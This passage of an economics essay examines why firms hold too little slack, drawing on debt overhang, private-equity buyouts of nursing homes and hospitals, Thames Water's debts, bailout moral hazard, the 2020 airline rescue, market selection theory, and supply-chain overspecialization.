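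| With the buffer | 100 | 24 | 124 |

If nothing goes wrong, the owners keep the 30 left after the debt. After a breakdown they get nothing, with or without the buffer. Buying the buffer would cost them 3 and gain them nothing, so they refuse. If the firm had no debt, the owners would receive the whole 4 and would buy the buffer.

Economists call this problem debt overhang. In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, Myers (1976, published 1977) showed that a firm with risky debt will sometimes pass up investments worth more than they cost. He focused on growth opportunities but noted that the argument also covers maintenance, training and any other spending a firm can choose to skip.

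The owners would buy the buffer if the firm owed less than 70, so moderate borrowing does not remove it in this example. If the firm owed 80, the buffer would leave them with 20 after a breakdown, which is worth 2 on average, still less than the buffer costs.

Lenders can foresee this, so if they expect the owners to skip the buffer, they will pay only 96 for a promise of 100, ignoring interest. The owners would like to commit themselves to the buffer, because it costs 3 and the commitment would let them raise 4 more. Myers argues that lenders could hardly ever enforce such a commitment. Limited liability protects shareholders from demands for more money, and managers who want to skip an investment can always give a pessimistic estimate of its value. Setting the money aside in advance would work, but it would also force the firm to spend it even if the investment turned out to be bad.

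The lenders could also pay the 3 themselves, since they stand to gain 4. A single bank might do so, but a hundred bondholders would each prefer the others to pay.

### How a buyout adds to the pressure

Private-equity firms pool investors' money in funds, buy companies and try to sell them at a profit. In a leveraged buyout, most of the price comes from loans that the acquired company has to repay. Interest is due even in a bad year, which leaves less for staff and repairs. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) explains that a fund's managers usually receive 20% of the profit and keep a company for three to seven years.

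Owners can add debt later to pay themselves a dividend. Suppose the firm in the example owes only 60. Its owners would buy the buffer, and their stake would be worth 64 after paying for it. The firm then promises to repay a second lender 40 after it has repaid the first. This lender expects the owners to skip the buffer, so it lends only 36. The owners take the 36 as a dividend and keep a stake worth 27, for a total of 63. The dividend costs them 1, the net value of the lost buffer.

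The owners must therefore have some other reason to borrow. Interest is usually tax-deductible, and lenders do not always see the risk. Borrowing can also return cash to a fund early, which raises its annual rate of return, a common measure of success in the industry. A fund that invests 100 and gets back 200 after five years earns about 15% a year. If it gets back 100 after one year and the other 100 after five, it earns about 32%.

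Selling a company's buildings and renting them back also brings in cash early. In 2007 the Carlyle Group bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's property for $6.1 billion, and the chain began paying rent on homes it had owned. The chain eventually could not pay its rent and interest, and it entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018. A company that owns its buildings can borrow against them in an emergency, so the sale used up a financial buffer and added a fixed cost.

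An owner who plans to sell has less time to be hurt by a missing buffer, as does a manager who expects to leave in five years. But a buyer who notices worn-out equipment will offer less, so owners are most tempted to cut buffers that are hard to inspect. The evidence that planned exits thin buffers is weak. Gupta and colleagues tested whether nursing homes deteriorated more when the fund that owned them was older and so had less time to return its investors' money. The estimates were in that direction but were not statistically significant.

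### Nursing homes and emergency departments

The nursing home study covers about 12,400 American for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private-equity firms bought 1,674. It compares 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients before and after the buyouts and across homes. Before adjusting for patients' health, deaths rose by only 2% after a buyout. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm.

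To correct for this, the researchers relied on patients' tendency to choose a home nearby. People who live closer to a private-equity home than to any other are more likely to go there, but are otherwise much like those who live further away. On this comparison, going to a private-equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by about 2 percentage points, an 11% increase. This implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

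Nursing assistants and practical nurses, who do most of the daily care, worked about 3% fewer hours after a buyout, or about five minutes less per patient per day. Registered nurses, whom regulators watch more closely, worked 10% more hours. Interest payments more than tripled and rent on buildings rose by 77%, while net income did not change.

Debt probably contributed, because staffing and quality ratings fell more at homes that already had larger liabilities before the buyout. But thinner staffing cannot account for most of the deaths. Using earlier research on nursing hours, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the cuts would raise mortality by about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of the total increase. Medicare's payment system also matters. It pays a fixed daily rate regardless of quality, and the fall in ratings came entirely from homes that got an above-median share of their revenue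 from Medicare.

These deaths happened in ordinary years, so some of the missing nursing hours were probably needed for routine care and were never slack. A test of buffers would have to look at an emergency, and the best available one suggests that private-equity ownership did not thin them. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies that found private-equity homes did as well as others, or better, in the COVID-19 pandemic, but they caution that the buyers may have picked homes where the virus later spread less. The campaign group PESP quotes an early version of their paper as finding that cash on hand fell by about 38% after a buyout. That would be a direct loss of slack, but the figure is not in the main text of the 2023 revision.

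Hospitals made larger cuts after private-equity firms acquired them. In 2025 Sneha Kannan and colleagues compared 49 acquired American hospitals with 293 similar ones, using Medicare records from 2009 to 2019. Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that the acquired hospitals cut salary spending by 18% in emergency departments and 16% in intensive care, relative to the others, and employed 11.6% fewer full-time staff. Deaths in emergency departments rose by 7 per 10,000 visits, from a baseline of 52. Private-equity firms tend to buy hospitals in fairly good financial health, so few of these cuts can have been attempts to save a failing hospital.

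The acquired hospitals also transferred more patients, especially the sickest, to other hospitals, in effect using those hospitals' spare capacity. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that mortality in intensive care did not change significantly, although the pay cuts there were nearly as deep. The transfers make this result harder to interpret, because the units may have had staff to spare or the patients most at risk may have gone elsewhere.

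The study did not compare private-equity buyouts with other kinds of takeover, so any new owner might have had a similar effect. The results for hospitals are also mixed. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, which covered more than 21 million Medicare patients, found that 30-day mortality from heart attacks was 1.4 percentage points lower after acquisition. It found no significant change for the other four conditions.

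### Private-equity owners who added capacity

Airports are a strong counterexample. *All Clear for Takeoff* (Howell, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies privatized airports around the world. To account for the possibility that private-equity funds pick better airports, it uses close auctions in which both these funds and other firms bid. Performance improved under private-equity ownership but not under privatization in general. The funds added physical capacity and attracted new airlines, and the researchers found no evidence of cost reductions or layoffs.

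The gains were concentrated at airports with a competitor nearby and under longer leases. An airline can move its flights if service gets worse, and a long lease gives the owner time to profit from a new terminal. Nursing home patients are less able to switch, and a third of them go to the nearest home. Gupta and colleagues cite another study, which found that private equity increased the availability of nurses at nursing homes in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones. So the effect of a buyout depends heavily on whether the owner or the customers lose when quality falls.

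New capacity does not necessarily add slack. The airports also handled more traffic, and a larger terminal that is just as full copes no better with a storm.

The 2008 financial crisis tested whether indebted companies would cut back when credit dried up. Bernstein, Lerner and Mezzanotti (2019), in *Private Equity and Financial Fragility during the Crisis*, compared British companies backed by private equity with similar companies without it. The backed companies cut investment less, raised more debt and equity, and gained market share. The effect was strongest at companies that would otherwise have struggled to raise money, and at those whose private-equity owners had the most resources when the crisis began.

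In these cases the buffer was the fund's own money, which it could send to whichever company needed it. This is consistent with debt overhang, which predicts that owners will refuse to pay for a buffer only when the debt is so large that their share of the benefit is worth less than the cost. In the earlier example, the owners still pay for the buffer if the firm owes 60. A fund's money also helps most when a company is short of credit. It cannot quickly replace experienced nurses or maintenance crews. Bernstein, Lerner and Mezzanotti note in *Private Equity and Portfolio Companies* that studies of normal times generally find that private-equity companies become more productive but employ fewer people.

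### Debt and price regulation at Thames Water

Thames Water supplies 16 million customers in London and the surrounding region. It had no debt when the British government privatized it in 1989. By September 30, 2026, it owed £19.81 billion, £1.29 billion more than six months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026). Critics have long complained that past owners took dividends while the debt grew.

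Business Quarter's *Thames Water debt rises as profits fall* (2026) reports that pre-tax profit for those six months fell by 62%, to £156 million, as operating, investment and financing costs rose. Leaks and supply outages also increased during Britain's hottest summer on record, according to the company's account in EconoTimes' *Thames Water Pre-Tax Profit Falls to £156 Million as Debt Climbs* (2026). Heat can break well-maintained pipes as well as neglected ones, so one summer's failures do not show how much maintenance the company had skipped.

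The shareholders' behaviour looks like debt overhang. MyFinanceReporter's *Thames Water Creditors Propose Enhanced £1 Billion Rescue Package* (2025) reports that they agreed in July 2023 to put in £750 million, then refused in March 2024 to provide promised funding. Because so much debt ranked ahead of their equity, much of any new money would have made the lenders safer. But the shareholders gave a different reason, calling the business plan "uninvestable" because of the regulator's conditions.

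Their explanation could hold even without debt. The regulator, Ofwat, limits what water companies may charge. Suppose the firm in the example has no debt, but price rules let it keep only half of the 40 that the buffer saves after a breakdown, and customers get the rest. The buffer is then worth 2 to the owners and still costs 3, so they refuse it. Writing off debt would not change that decision, though a higher price might. If the firm also had heavy debts, lenders would get much of the benefit from the higher price.

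Penalties make the two causes even harder to separate. The EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), a summary of a report by members of Parliament, forecasts more than £900 million in penalties for Thames Water over five years. The committee calls this a "doom loop" because money spent on fines cannot go into repairs. A company with little debt could raise the money elsewhere more easily. Comparing upkeep at water companies with different levels of debt under the same price rules would help show how much of the damage comes from borrowing.

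Thames Water's rescue will not be a clean test of whether debt thins operating buffers. Its senior creditors have offered £3.5 billion of equity and would write off £6.4 billion, about 40% of their main class of debt, according to Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). They would also lend more than £6.5 billion. If all the new loans were added to the remaining debt, the company would owe about as much as before, although it would have more equity and, presumably, better pipes. The creditors also want relief from fines, so the plan would change the company's debt and its regulation at the same time.

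In Myers's theory, a takeover by lenders can end debt overhang, because the people who gain from repairs then decide whether to pay for them. The EFRA Committee doubts that this would work here, because it believes the creditors, a consortium of more than 100 firms, mainly want to extract value quickly. In September it urged the government to reject their offer and consider special administration, in which a court-approved administrator runs the company until it has new owners. The state could then bear some of the losses.

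Thames Water's board has recommended the creditors' plan to Ofwat, which had not decided by December 2 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*). Senior creditors have agreed to postpone repayments due in 2027 until March 2028. A court will consider this extension on January 13 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors*). The extension would give the company more time but would not reduce what it owes, so any new shareholder's money would still largely benefit the lenders.

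## Do expected bailouts make thin buffers profitable?

If Thames Water goes into special administration, taxpayers may bear some of its losses. A firm that expects such help has less reason to prepare for trouble or avoid risk. Economists call this moral hazard.

Suppose a buffer costs 10 a year and prevents a loss of 1,000 that has a 2% chance of happening each year. The buffer prevents an average loss of 20 a year, so a firm that bears the whole loss will buy it. If the firm expects the state to cover 80% of the loss, its own share is only 200, and the buffer is worth only 4 a year to it. The firm then saves an average of 6 a year by going without the buffer, while taxpayers lose an average of 16.

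The firm doesn't have to be certain of a rescue. If it puts the chance of one at *q*, the buffer is worth 20 × (1 − 0.8*q*) to the firm, which is less than 10 whenever *q* is above 62.5%.

An automated planner given the firm's true payoffs would also go without the buffer. It would already have the right probability of disaster and cost to the firm, so a better risk model would not bring the buffer back. A model that accounted for past rescues might even lead the firm to drop a buffer that a manager who had never considered a rescue would buy. Debt overhang also leads owners to skip worthwhile buffers, but lenders can charge for that risk in advance, while taxpayers usually don't charge for the risk of a bailout.

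### Why it can pay to fail together

A government may let one firm fail but find it very hard to let a whole industry fail. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, Farhi and Tirole (2012) model banks that decide how much short-term debt to take on. More short-term debt lets a bank invest more but leaves it short of cash in a crisis. The government can help by lowering interest rates, but this also subsidizes bad projects elsewhere in the economy. That harm is much the same however many banks are in trouble, so a rescue is worthwhile only when many banks need it.

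Suppose ten firms each face the choice above and one event threatens them all. Helping each failing firm brings the economy 500 more than the help costs, but a rescue also does 2,750 of general damage, however many firms it covers. The government will therefore step in only if at least six firms are failing. If the other nine firms hold buffers, the tenth would fail alone and get no help, so its buffer is worth 20 and it buys one. If the other nine have no buffers, a rescue is certain, and the tenth firm's buffer is worth only 4.

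Either situation can last, because no firm gains by changing course alone. As Farhi and Tirole put it, it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". But the firms prefer the situation without buffers, which costs each of them 4 a year instead of 10. The public then pays an average of 21.5 a year per firm, including the general damage.

The government would like to promise that it will never rescue anyone, but the firms know it would break that promise if they all failed. Breaking up large banks doesn't help in this model, because ten small banks with the same weakness still fail together. Farhi and Tirole instead recommend requiring banks to hold enough liquid assets.

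When the banks in the model can choose which risks to take, they choose the same ones as their rivals. Acharya and Yorulmazer call this the "too-many-to-fail" problem. When only a few banks fail, the survivors can buy them, which gives each bank a reason to take different risks from the rest. Banks will still herd if a rescue is worth more to them than the chance to buy a failed rival. According to Farhi and Tirole, later work by Acharya and Yorulmazer found a partial remedy in paying healthy banks to take over failed ones, which does much the same good in a crisis as a bailout but encourages banks to take different risks beforehand.

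This suggests that firms will protect themselves against a fire at their own plant but neglect hazards that would hit the whole industry. The argument applies best to financial buffers, because a government can supply cash within weeks. It is weaker for spare machines or trained crews, which firms have more reason to keep because a rescued firm still can't operate without them.

### The airline rescue of 2020

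American, Delta, United and Southwest, the four largest US airlines, earned $32.8 billion from 2017 to 2019. They paid 70% of it, about $23 billion, to shareholders, according to Fortune (2020). Four-fifths of that went to buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, leaving it with less cash for an emergency. In April 2020, US airlines carried 96% fewer passengers than a year earlier, according to GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2024).

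Congress responded by paying much of the industry's wage bill. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026) puts this payroll support at $59 billion over three rounds, including $42.8 billion for the four largest airlines. Those four have to repay only $12.5 billion of their share. The $23 billion they had paid to shareholders would have covered a little over half of that share, so the buybacks weakened them but do not fully explain why they needed a rescue.

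In return, the airlines agreed not to lay off workers, force them onto unpaid leave or cut their pay before set dates. They also accepted limits on executive pay. The first round barred buybacks and dividends until September 30, 2021, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *COVID Money Tracker*. Airlines could still pay people to leave, and about 50,000 employees retired early or left voluntarily in 2020. None of the main conditions that the Congressional Budget Office describes required airlines to hold larger reserves afterwards.

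The large airlines had to give the Treasury promissory notes, a form of debt, for 30% of the support above $100 million. They also gave it warrants, rights to buy shares at a fixed price, with an initial value of 10% of the notes. The Congressional Budget Office explains that warrants can reduce moral hazard because they make a rescue more expensive for shareholders.

If the state pays 800 on these terms in the earlier example, the firm has to repay 240 and give up warrants worth 24 (ignoring the $100 million allowance). Its share of the loss rises from 200 to 464, so the buffer is worth about 9.3, just less than it costs. Slightly harsher terms would have made the buffer worth buying. But the notes carried only 1% interest for the first five years, so this calculation overstates the real burden of repayment.

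The airlines showed little interest in help on stricter terms. The Treasury could lend up to $29 billion to airlines and related businesses, but it lent less than $2 billion, partly because payroll support was available. Several airlines also raised more than $50 billion from private lenders between March and September 2020. The first grants made this private borrowing easier, so it does not prove that the airlines could have managed without government aid.

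### What happened to the buffers afterwards

Southwest has since cut some of its financial buffers. In 2025 it earned $441 million but spent $2.6 billion on buybacks and $399 million on dividends (Southwest Airlines, 2026). It also repaid $1.6 billion of its payroll support debt early and ended the year with $3.2 billion in cash. It stopped buying fuel hedges, which are contracts that pay out when fuel prices rise. View from the Wing's *Southwest Airlines Slashes Profit By $1 Billion As Customers Pull Back* adds that Southwest replaced its cash target with a liquidity target, which it would meet partly through credit lines.

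Fuel prices then rose sharply in 2026 because of conflict in the Middle East. In the second quarter, Southwest spent $889 million more on fuel than a year earlier but still made a $233 million profit (Southwest Airlines, 2026). Revenue per unit of capacity rose 16%, so passengers probably paid for much of the extra fuel. Southwest also had $15.7 billion of aircraft and other assets that it had not pledged to lenders. Its remaining buffers were enough for this shock, but higher fares can't cover an airline's costs when almost nobody is flying.

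Spirit, a low-cost airline that had filed for bankruptcy twice in recent years, did not survive the rise in fuel prices. It stopped flying on May 2, after a last-minute government rescue fell through (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The government would have lent Spirit $500 million in exchange for warrants on a significant stake, according to Skift. A group of budget airlines had also asked for $2.5 billion (Axios, *Airline megamerger hopes fade, as budget airlines seek Trump help*, 2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy opposed that request, saying that some airlines had seen the Spirit talks as a chance to get money "not necessarily based on need, but based on opportunity" (The McDowell News, *SPIRIT AIRLINES SHUTS DOWN*).

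The contrast with 2020 broadly fits the theory that governments rescue firms that fail together. But the administration seriously considered saving Spirit alone, and the US government had helped America West Airlines in 2002, when it was in worse trouble than its competitors. Reynolds (2026), in *Flair Airlines secures $76-million bailout from Ottawa as fuel costs soar*, reported that Canada responded to the same fuel prices by lending the budget airline Flair 76 million Canadian dollars at below-market interest. A budget airline deciding how much cash to hold could not have been confident about whether its government would rescue it.

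### Taxpayers and a freight carrier

The 2020 rescue also covered Yellow, one of the largest freight carriers in the United States. The Treasury lent it $700 million on the grounds that it was critical to national security, although a congressional oversight commission questioned whether it qualified. Yellow already had a very poor credit rating, yet it paid less interest on these loans than on its borrowing before the pandemic. The government's budget office initially expected the loans to cost taxpayers $319 million, about 46% of the amount lent.

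In return, the Treasury received almost 30% of Yellow's shares, which were worth more than $200 million in December 2021 but became worthless when Yellow filed for bankruptcy in August 2023. Yellow still repaid the loans in full after selling its assets. Taxpayers therefore avoided the loss that officials had expected, but received little for the large risk they carried.

### Did managers count on a rescue?

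Defenders of such rescues can argue that it would be wasteful for every firm to insure itself against a pandemic. If ten firms each have an independent 2% chance of losing 1,000 in a given year, a shared fund of 2,000 will cover their losses in 99.9% of years. But if a pandemic hits all ten at once, they need 10,000. Since the SARS outbreak of 2003, private insurers have excluded revenue lost to pandemics, according to the Congressional Budget Office. A government can borrow the money after the disaster, so nobody has to keep it idle for decades.

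This is a good argument for having the state cover part of the loss, but it doesn't justify doing so for free. A flat fee of 16 a year wouldn't lead the firm to restore its buffer, because the firm would pay the fee whether or not it had one. If the state waived the fee for firms with buffers, not having a buffer would cost a firm 20 a year on average, so it would buy one for 10.

Shareholders may also lose heavily despite a rescue. When the Treasury auctioned its airline warrants in 2024, its rights to buy Southwest shares at 2020 and 2021 prices sold for $5.7 million, down from a value of about $200 million when it received them. Shareholders who expect heavy losses have a reason to want buffers even if they also expect a rescue.

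But an expected rescue can benefit them before any crisis by making borrowing cheaper. A lender who sees a 2% yearly chance of losing half a loan needs about 1 percentage point of extra interest. If the lender thinks there is an 80% chance that the state would prevent the loss, 0.2 points is enough. A firm with debts of 1,000 then saves 8 a year, and its shareholders keep those savings even if a later crisis makes their shares worthless.

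It is much harder to show that managers thinned their buffers because they expected help. Airlines had a precedent in the $15 billion rescue after the September 11, 2001, attacks, and Semafor argued after the pandemic that governments will keep saving airlines from outside shocks. But managers would have made the same buybacks if they had never imagined losing 96% of their passengers, or if they were under pressure to raise the return on assets. The Congressional Budget Office says only that the aid might have weakened airlines' incentives to prepare.

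Borrowing costs would provide better evidence. If two firms have similar debts, cash and profits, but lenders think only one is too important to fail, that firm should pay less interest. Such firms are often larger and safer for other reasons, so it would help to see how borrowing costs change when a government reveals its intentions. If lenders had been counting on a rescue, Frontier's borrowing costs should have risen relative to those of the large airlines when Duffy opposed aid on May 2. But Spirit stopped flying the same day, which removed a competitor and might have made Frontier look safer.

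Cheap borrowing would show that lenders expected a bailout, but not that managers acted on that expectation. To show that managers did, researchers would need to find that firms with this advantage held less cash than similar firms without it, especially against industry-wide shocks. A board paper that listed government aid among the company's sources of cash in a crisis would be more direct evidence.

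## Do competitive markets drive out firms that hold slack?

A firm that expects no rescue and knows exactly what its buffers are worth may still be unable to keep them. A rival without buffers has lower costs and can charge less until a disaster comes. If the careful firm closes before then, its managers' preferred objective hardly matters.

Economists first used the idea of market selection to defend theories based on the assumption that firms maximize profit. Critics had objected that nobody running a real firm knows enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that economists can do without the assumption, because only profitable firms survive, whatever their managers were trying to do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving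 are on that road, although none of them chose it for the petrol.

Milton Friedman went further than Alchian in 1953. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, Alchian expected surviving firms only to be better than their actual rivals, while Friedman held that selection lets economists treat firms as if they maximized their returns.

If this is right, slack can disappear without anyone deciding to cut it. A manager who keeps spare machines out of caution or habit will lose business to one who doesn't. Taken literally, though, Friedman's version implies that markets would favor firms that keep any buffer worth its cost, because a well-informed firm that maximizes its returns takes rare losses into account. Careful firms are still in danger because markets select on past profits, which can remain a poor guide to average profits for decades when disasters are rare.

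### Surviving until the shock comes

Suppose a shock has a 1 in 30 chance of happening each year. A firm without buffers then has about a 71% chance of going a decade without a shock, during which it can undercut a careful rival. If the careful firm has ten such rivals, each exposed to its own independent shock, about seven will get through the decade without one, and the careful firm is practically certain to face at least one lucky competitor. Alchian anticipated this, writing that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts.

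A long record of success proves little in these conditions. Of 1,000 firms without buffers, about 34 would go a century without a shock, and their managers might well credit efficiency for their success. Alchian borrowed a similar example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

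The careful firm can wait only as long as its cash lasts. Suppose it costs 101 a year to run with a buffer and 100 without one, and competition has pushed yearly revenue down to 100.5. The careful firm then loses 0.5 a year, so 5 in cash lasts ten years, and there is a 71% chance that it closes before the shock its buffer is meant for. To cut that chance to 10%, it would need 34 in cash, enough to last 68 years. That is about a third of a year's revenue and 34 times the yearly cost of the buffer.

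*Studies On Slack* (2020), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, makes the same point with animals on an imaginary planet. Once an eon, a solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Having a shield raises an animal's food needs by 1%, so unshielded animals outbreed shielded ones between flares until almost the only shielded animals left are a few new mutants. The next flare kills nearly everything else, the mutants repopulate the planet, and the cycle repeats. A ruler who cared about the species would order every animal to grow a shield, but no individual gains by growing one between flares.

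The result depends on how long an eon is. If shields slow growth by 1% per generation and the two kinds of animal start out equally common, fewer than 1% of animals will have shields after 500 generations. But if careful firms start with half the industry, and firms without buffers grow 1% a year faster by reinvesting what they save, careful firms will still have about 43% of the industry after 30 calm years. When shocks are this frequent and the handicap is this small, selection is too slow to remove careful firms.

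Careful firms may even outgrow their rivals in the long run. In this example, they grow faster on average if a shock destroys more than about 26% of a rival's capital. An owner maximizing average profit would want the buffer only if the loss were above 30%. The thresholds differ because growth compounds. A firm that loses 28% of its capital has to grow by 39% to recover. For losses between 26% and 30%, selection therefore favours a buffer that such an owner would refuse.

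Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a related result by Dutta and Radner. Owners who maximize the expected value of their dividends leave only a limited amount of cash in the firm, and some run of bad years will eventually exhaust it. The rules that give a firm the best chance of surviving require it to keep more cash.

Price competition can close a firm that holds slack within ten years, while competition through growth may take centuries to remove it.

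### When selection keeps some slack

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his doctoral research, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964). He built simple models of an industry in which firms follow fixed habits and the successful ones expand. He later reported in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016) that Friedman's conclusion depended on several key assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

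Winter and Richard Nelson later described a case in which the conclusion does hold. Prices are fixed, every firm can use the same technology, and firms grow from retained earnings. One kind of firm is then always the most profitable, and it takes over. But Nelson and Winter also warned that the most profitable habits may change with market conditions. Slack is a clear example, since it only adds costs in a calm year but may be worth a great deal in a bad one.

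As firms that hold slack disappear, spare capacity becomes scarcer, so those that remain can earn more in the next shock. Suppose a buffer costs each firm 1 a year, and a shock every 30 years brings emergency orders worth 150 in extra profit, shared equally among the firms that can still deliver. Ten firms with buffers would earn 15 each, half of what their buffers cost over those 30 years. Five would earn 30 each and break even. Selection should therefore reduce the number of firms with buffers to about five and then stop.

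This protection depends on customers paying more in an emergency. If contracts, price controls or fear of public anger limit the extra profit to 20, even a single careful firm can't recover its costs. The outcome may not be stable either. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that when prices respond to the mix of firms, an industry may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

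Firms also keep slack out of habit. Research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the 1950s and 1960s found that large firms mostly set prices, output and inputs by standard procedures, without comparing the alternatives each time. A firm may keep a spare machine for years because nobody has checked whether it needs one. An automated planner that reviews every procedure would make such slack less likely to last, even if competition did not increase.

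Selection among firms is also slow and noisy. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, simulations by Carroll and Harrison took a very long time to approach a stable mix of organizations, and weaker strategies often survived because they had become established early. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in the same issue, a firm's results depend on skill and on luck that persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the very best results come increasingly from luck, so selection can work against the most skilled firms. Thin buffers produce something like this luck, because a firm with thin buffers does a little better every year until it does much worse.

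### Can investors wait?

Investors could cover the careful firm's losses until the shock arrives. Slate Star Codex compares the stock market to a time machine that sends future profits back to people who need money now. An inventor with a good plan for fusion power can raise money and work on it for ten years, but an animal with a third of an eye gets no help from the eye's future usefulness.

This helps careful firms only if investors judge rare risks well. In theory, selection should weed out investors who don't. Blume and Easley report that under ideal conditions, where people can trade on every possible event and are all equally patient, only those with correct beliefs keep their wealth in the long run.

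When shocks are rare, competition can take decades to favor the investors who estimate the risk correctly. In a simple example, two investors bet against each other every year on whether a shock will come, and each divides their money between the two outcomes according to their own estimate. The careful investor correctly puts the chance at 1 in 30, and the complacent one puts it at 1 in 100. Over a calm decade, the complacent investor's wealth grows by about 27% relative to the careful investor's. In a year with a shock, the careful investor's relative wealth more than triples. On average the careful investor gains on the complacent one, but the ratio of their wealth takes about 40 years to double, and few fund managers could keep their clients that long.

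Real markets also lack most of the necessary bets. For example, nobody can easily trade on the chance that one factory will run out of brake valves. Blume and Easley show that selection can fail when such markets are missing. If optimists push up the price of an asset, sensible investors may reasonably decide to save less, which leaves more and more of the wealth with the optimists.

For the same reason, past share returns are weak evidence about buffers. If shocks come every 30 years on average, two decades of returns have about an even chance of including none. The firms with the thinnest buffers would then look like the best investments, even if they were the worst. Evidence from a disaster has the opposite bias. French firms with low inventories lost much more output than other firms in the COVID-19 disruptions, as an earlier section mentioned, but a fair comparison would also subtract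 what the other firms had spent on holding stock in the years before.

### Rules that bind all the rivals

Slate Star Codex argues that competition can preserve slack when it operates at two levels. Each cell in a body would do best by multiplying as fast as it can, as cancer cells do. Bodies that fail to stop cancer cells die, so evolution has favoured bodies that enforce shared rules, for example through an immune system that kills cancerous cells. Universities might similarly benefit from giving researchers tenure, if a scholar with a secure job can spend years on an important problem while one facing a yearly review has to publish quickly.

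The essay mostly uses "slack" to mean freedom from competition, which is broader than spare capacity, but its argument also applies to spare capacity. Toyota's chip stockpile is an example. A supplier that held months of chips on its own would have had higher costs than its rivals. Toyota required its suppliers to hold the stock and helped pay for it, so no supplier bore the cost alone. Toyota and its suppliers then competed as a group against other carmakers and their suppliers.

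Competition should have spread the practice of holding large chip reserves, but most of the industry has still not built them. One shortage was not enough to drive out the firms without reserves, and firms easily drop the lesson because holding reserves costs money every year.

Punishing a group for a bad outcome may not make its members careful. The essay describes an experiment in which scientists killed off any population of insects that grew too large, hoping to breed insects that had fewer young. The insects instead evolved to eat one another's young, which was the easiest way to keep a population small when no rule applied to each insect.

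### Why far-sighted firms still hold too little

Markets may also end up fragile for reasons other than selection. In the model by Elliott, Golub and Leduc described earlier, firms understand their own risks perfectly but still invest too little in reliable suppliers, because their customers receive part of the benefit. *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains* (Ferrari and Pesaresi, 2026) groups that model with others, including work by Capponi and colleagues, in which coordination problems, public goods or missing markets make supply chains fragile. In Ferrari and Pesaresi's own model, a similar problem arises in the design of parts.

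A supplier can make a part that suits a few customers extremely well or one that suits many customers fairly well. The specialized part is worth more when it fits. But a manufacturer that loses its supplier of a specialized part will take longer to find a replacement, and it can't finish its product until it does.

Suppose a product needs ten parts from ten suppliers, and each supplier earns the value of its own part if the product gets made. A specialized part is worth 11, and the manufacturer has a 90% chance of getting one that fits. A standard part is worth 10, and the manufacturer has a 95% chance of getting one.

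| All ten suppliers choose | Value of the product | Chance that all ten parts are available | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized parts | 110 | 35% | 38 |
| Standard parts | 100 | 60% | 60 |

Standard parts are clearly better for the group, but each supplier specializes because 11 × 0.90 = 9.9 is more than 10 × 0.95 = 9.5. Its income also depends on the chance that the other nine parts are available, but that chance is the same whichever design it picks. If one supplier switched to a standard part while the others stayed specialized, it would lose about 0.15 on average and the other nine would gain about 1.9 in total.

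If the product needed only one part, 9.9 would be the right figure for everybody and specializing would do no harm. Ferrari and Pesaresi likewise find that the problem disappears when production needs a single input. In their electric car example, a battery maker that chooses a very specialized design does not take into account the sales that tyre and camera makers lose when a carmaker can't find a battery that fits.

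They define resilience as the chance that production resumes in a given period after a disruption. If that chance is 50% a month, the average stoppage lasts two months, and at 25% it lasts four. A part whose suppliers rarely fail may therefore be more likely to stop production than one whose suppliers fail often. If a part has a 10% chance of disruption each year and manufacturers can replace it immediately 95% of the time, it stops production in 0.5% of years. A part with a 2% chance of disruption stops production in 1% of years if manufacturers can replace it immediately only half the time.

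Long-term relationships work against overspecialization, because a supplier that specializes leaves more manufacturers searching, which makes it easier for other suppliers to find buyers. Ferrari and Pesaresi show that overspecialization still occurs when products need several inputs. It also persists when manufacturers hold inventories, buy the same part from several suppliers or make some parts themselves.

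One remedy is to pay a fixed subsidy to manufacturers that are producing. The subsidy makes them willing to pay more for parts, so suppliers earn more on each sale, lose more when production stops, and therefore choose less specialized designs. Ferrari and Pesaresi admit that taxing households to subsidize profitable firms might be politically impossible, and suggest compatibility standards, like the European rule on USB-C chargers, as an alternative. General-purpose chips helped Toyota's supplier Denso cope with the Nexperia disruption, which makes this alternative plausible.

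This theoretical model does not measure how overspecialized real parts are. Still, like the model by Elliott and colleagues, it counts against the view that optimization itself destroys resilience, because a planner who optimizes for everyone gives up some output in normal times for a faster recovery.

### How much choice is left

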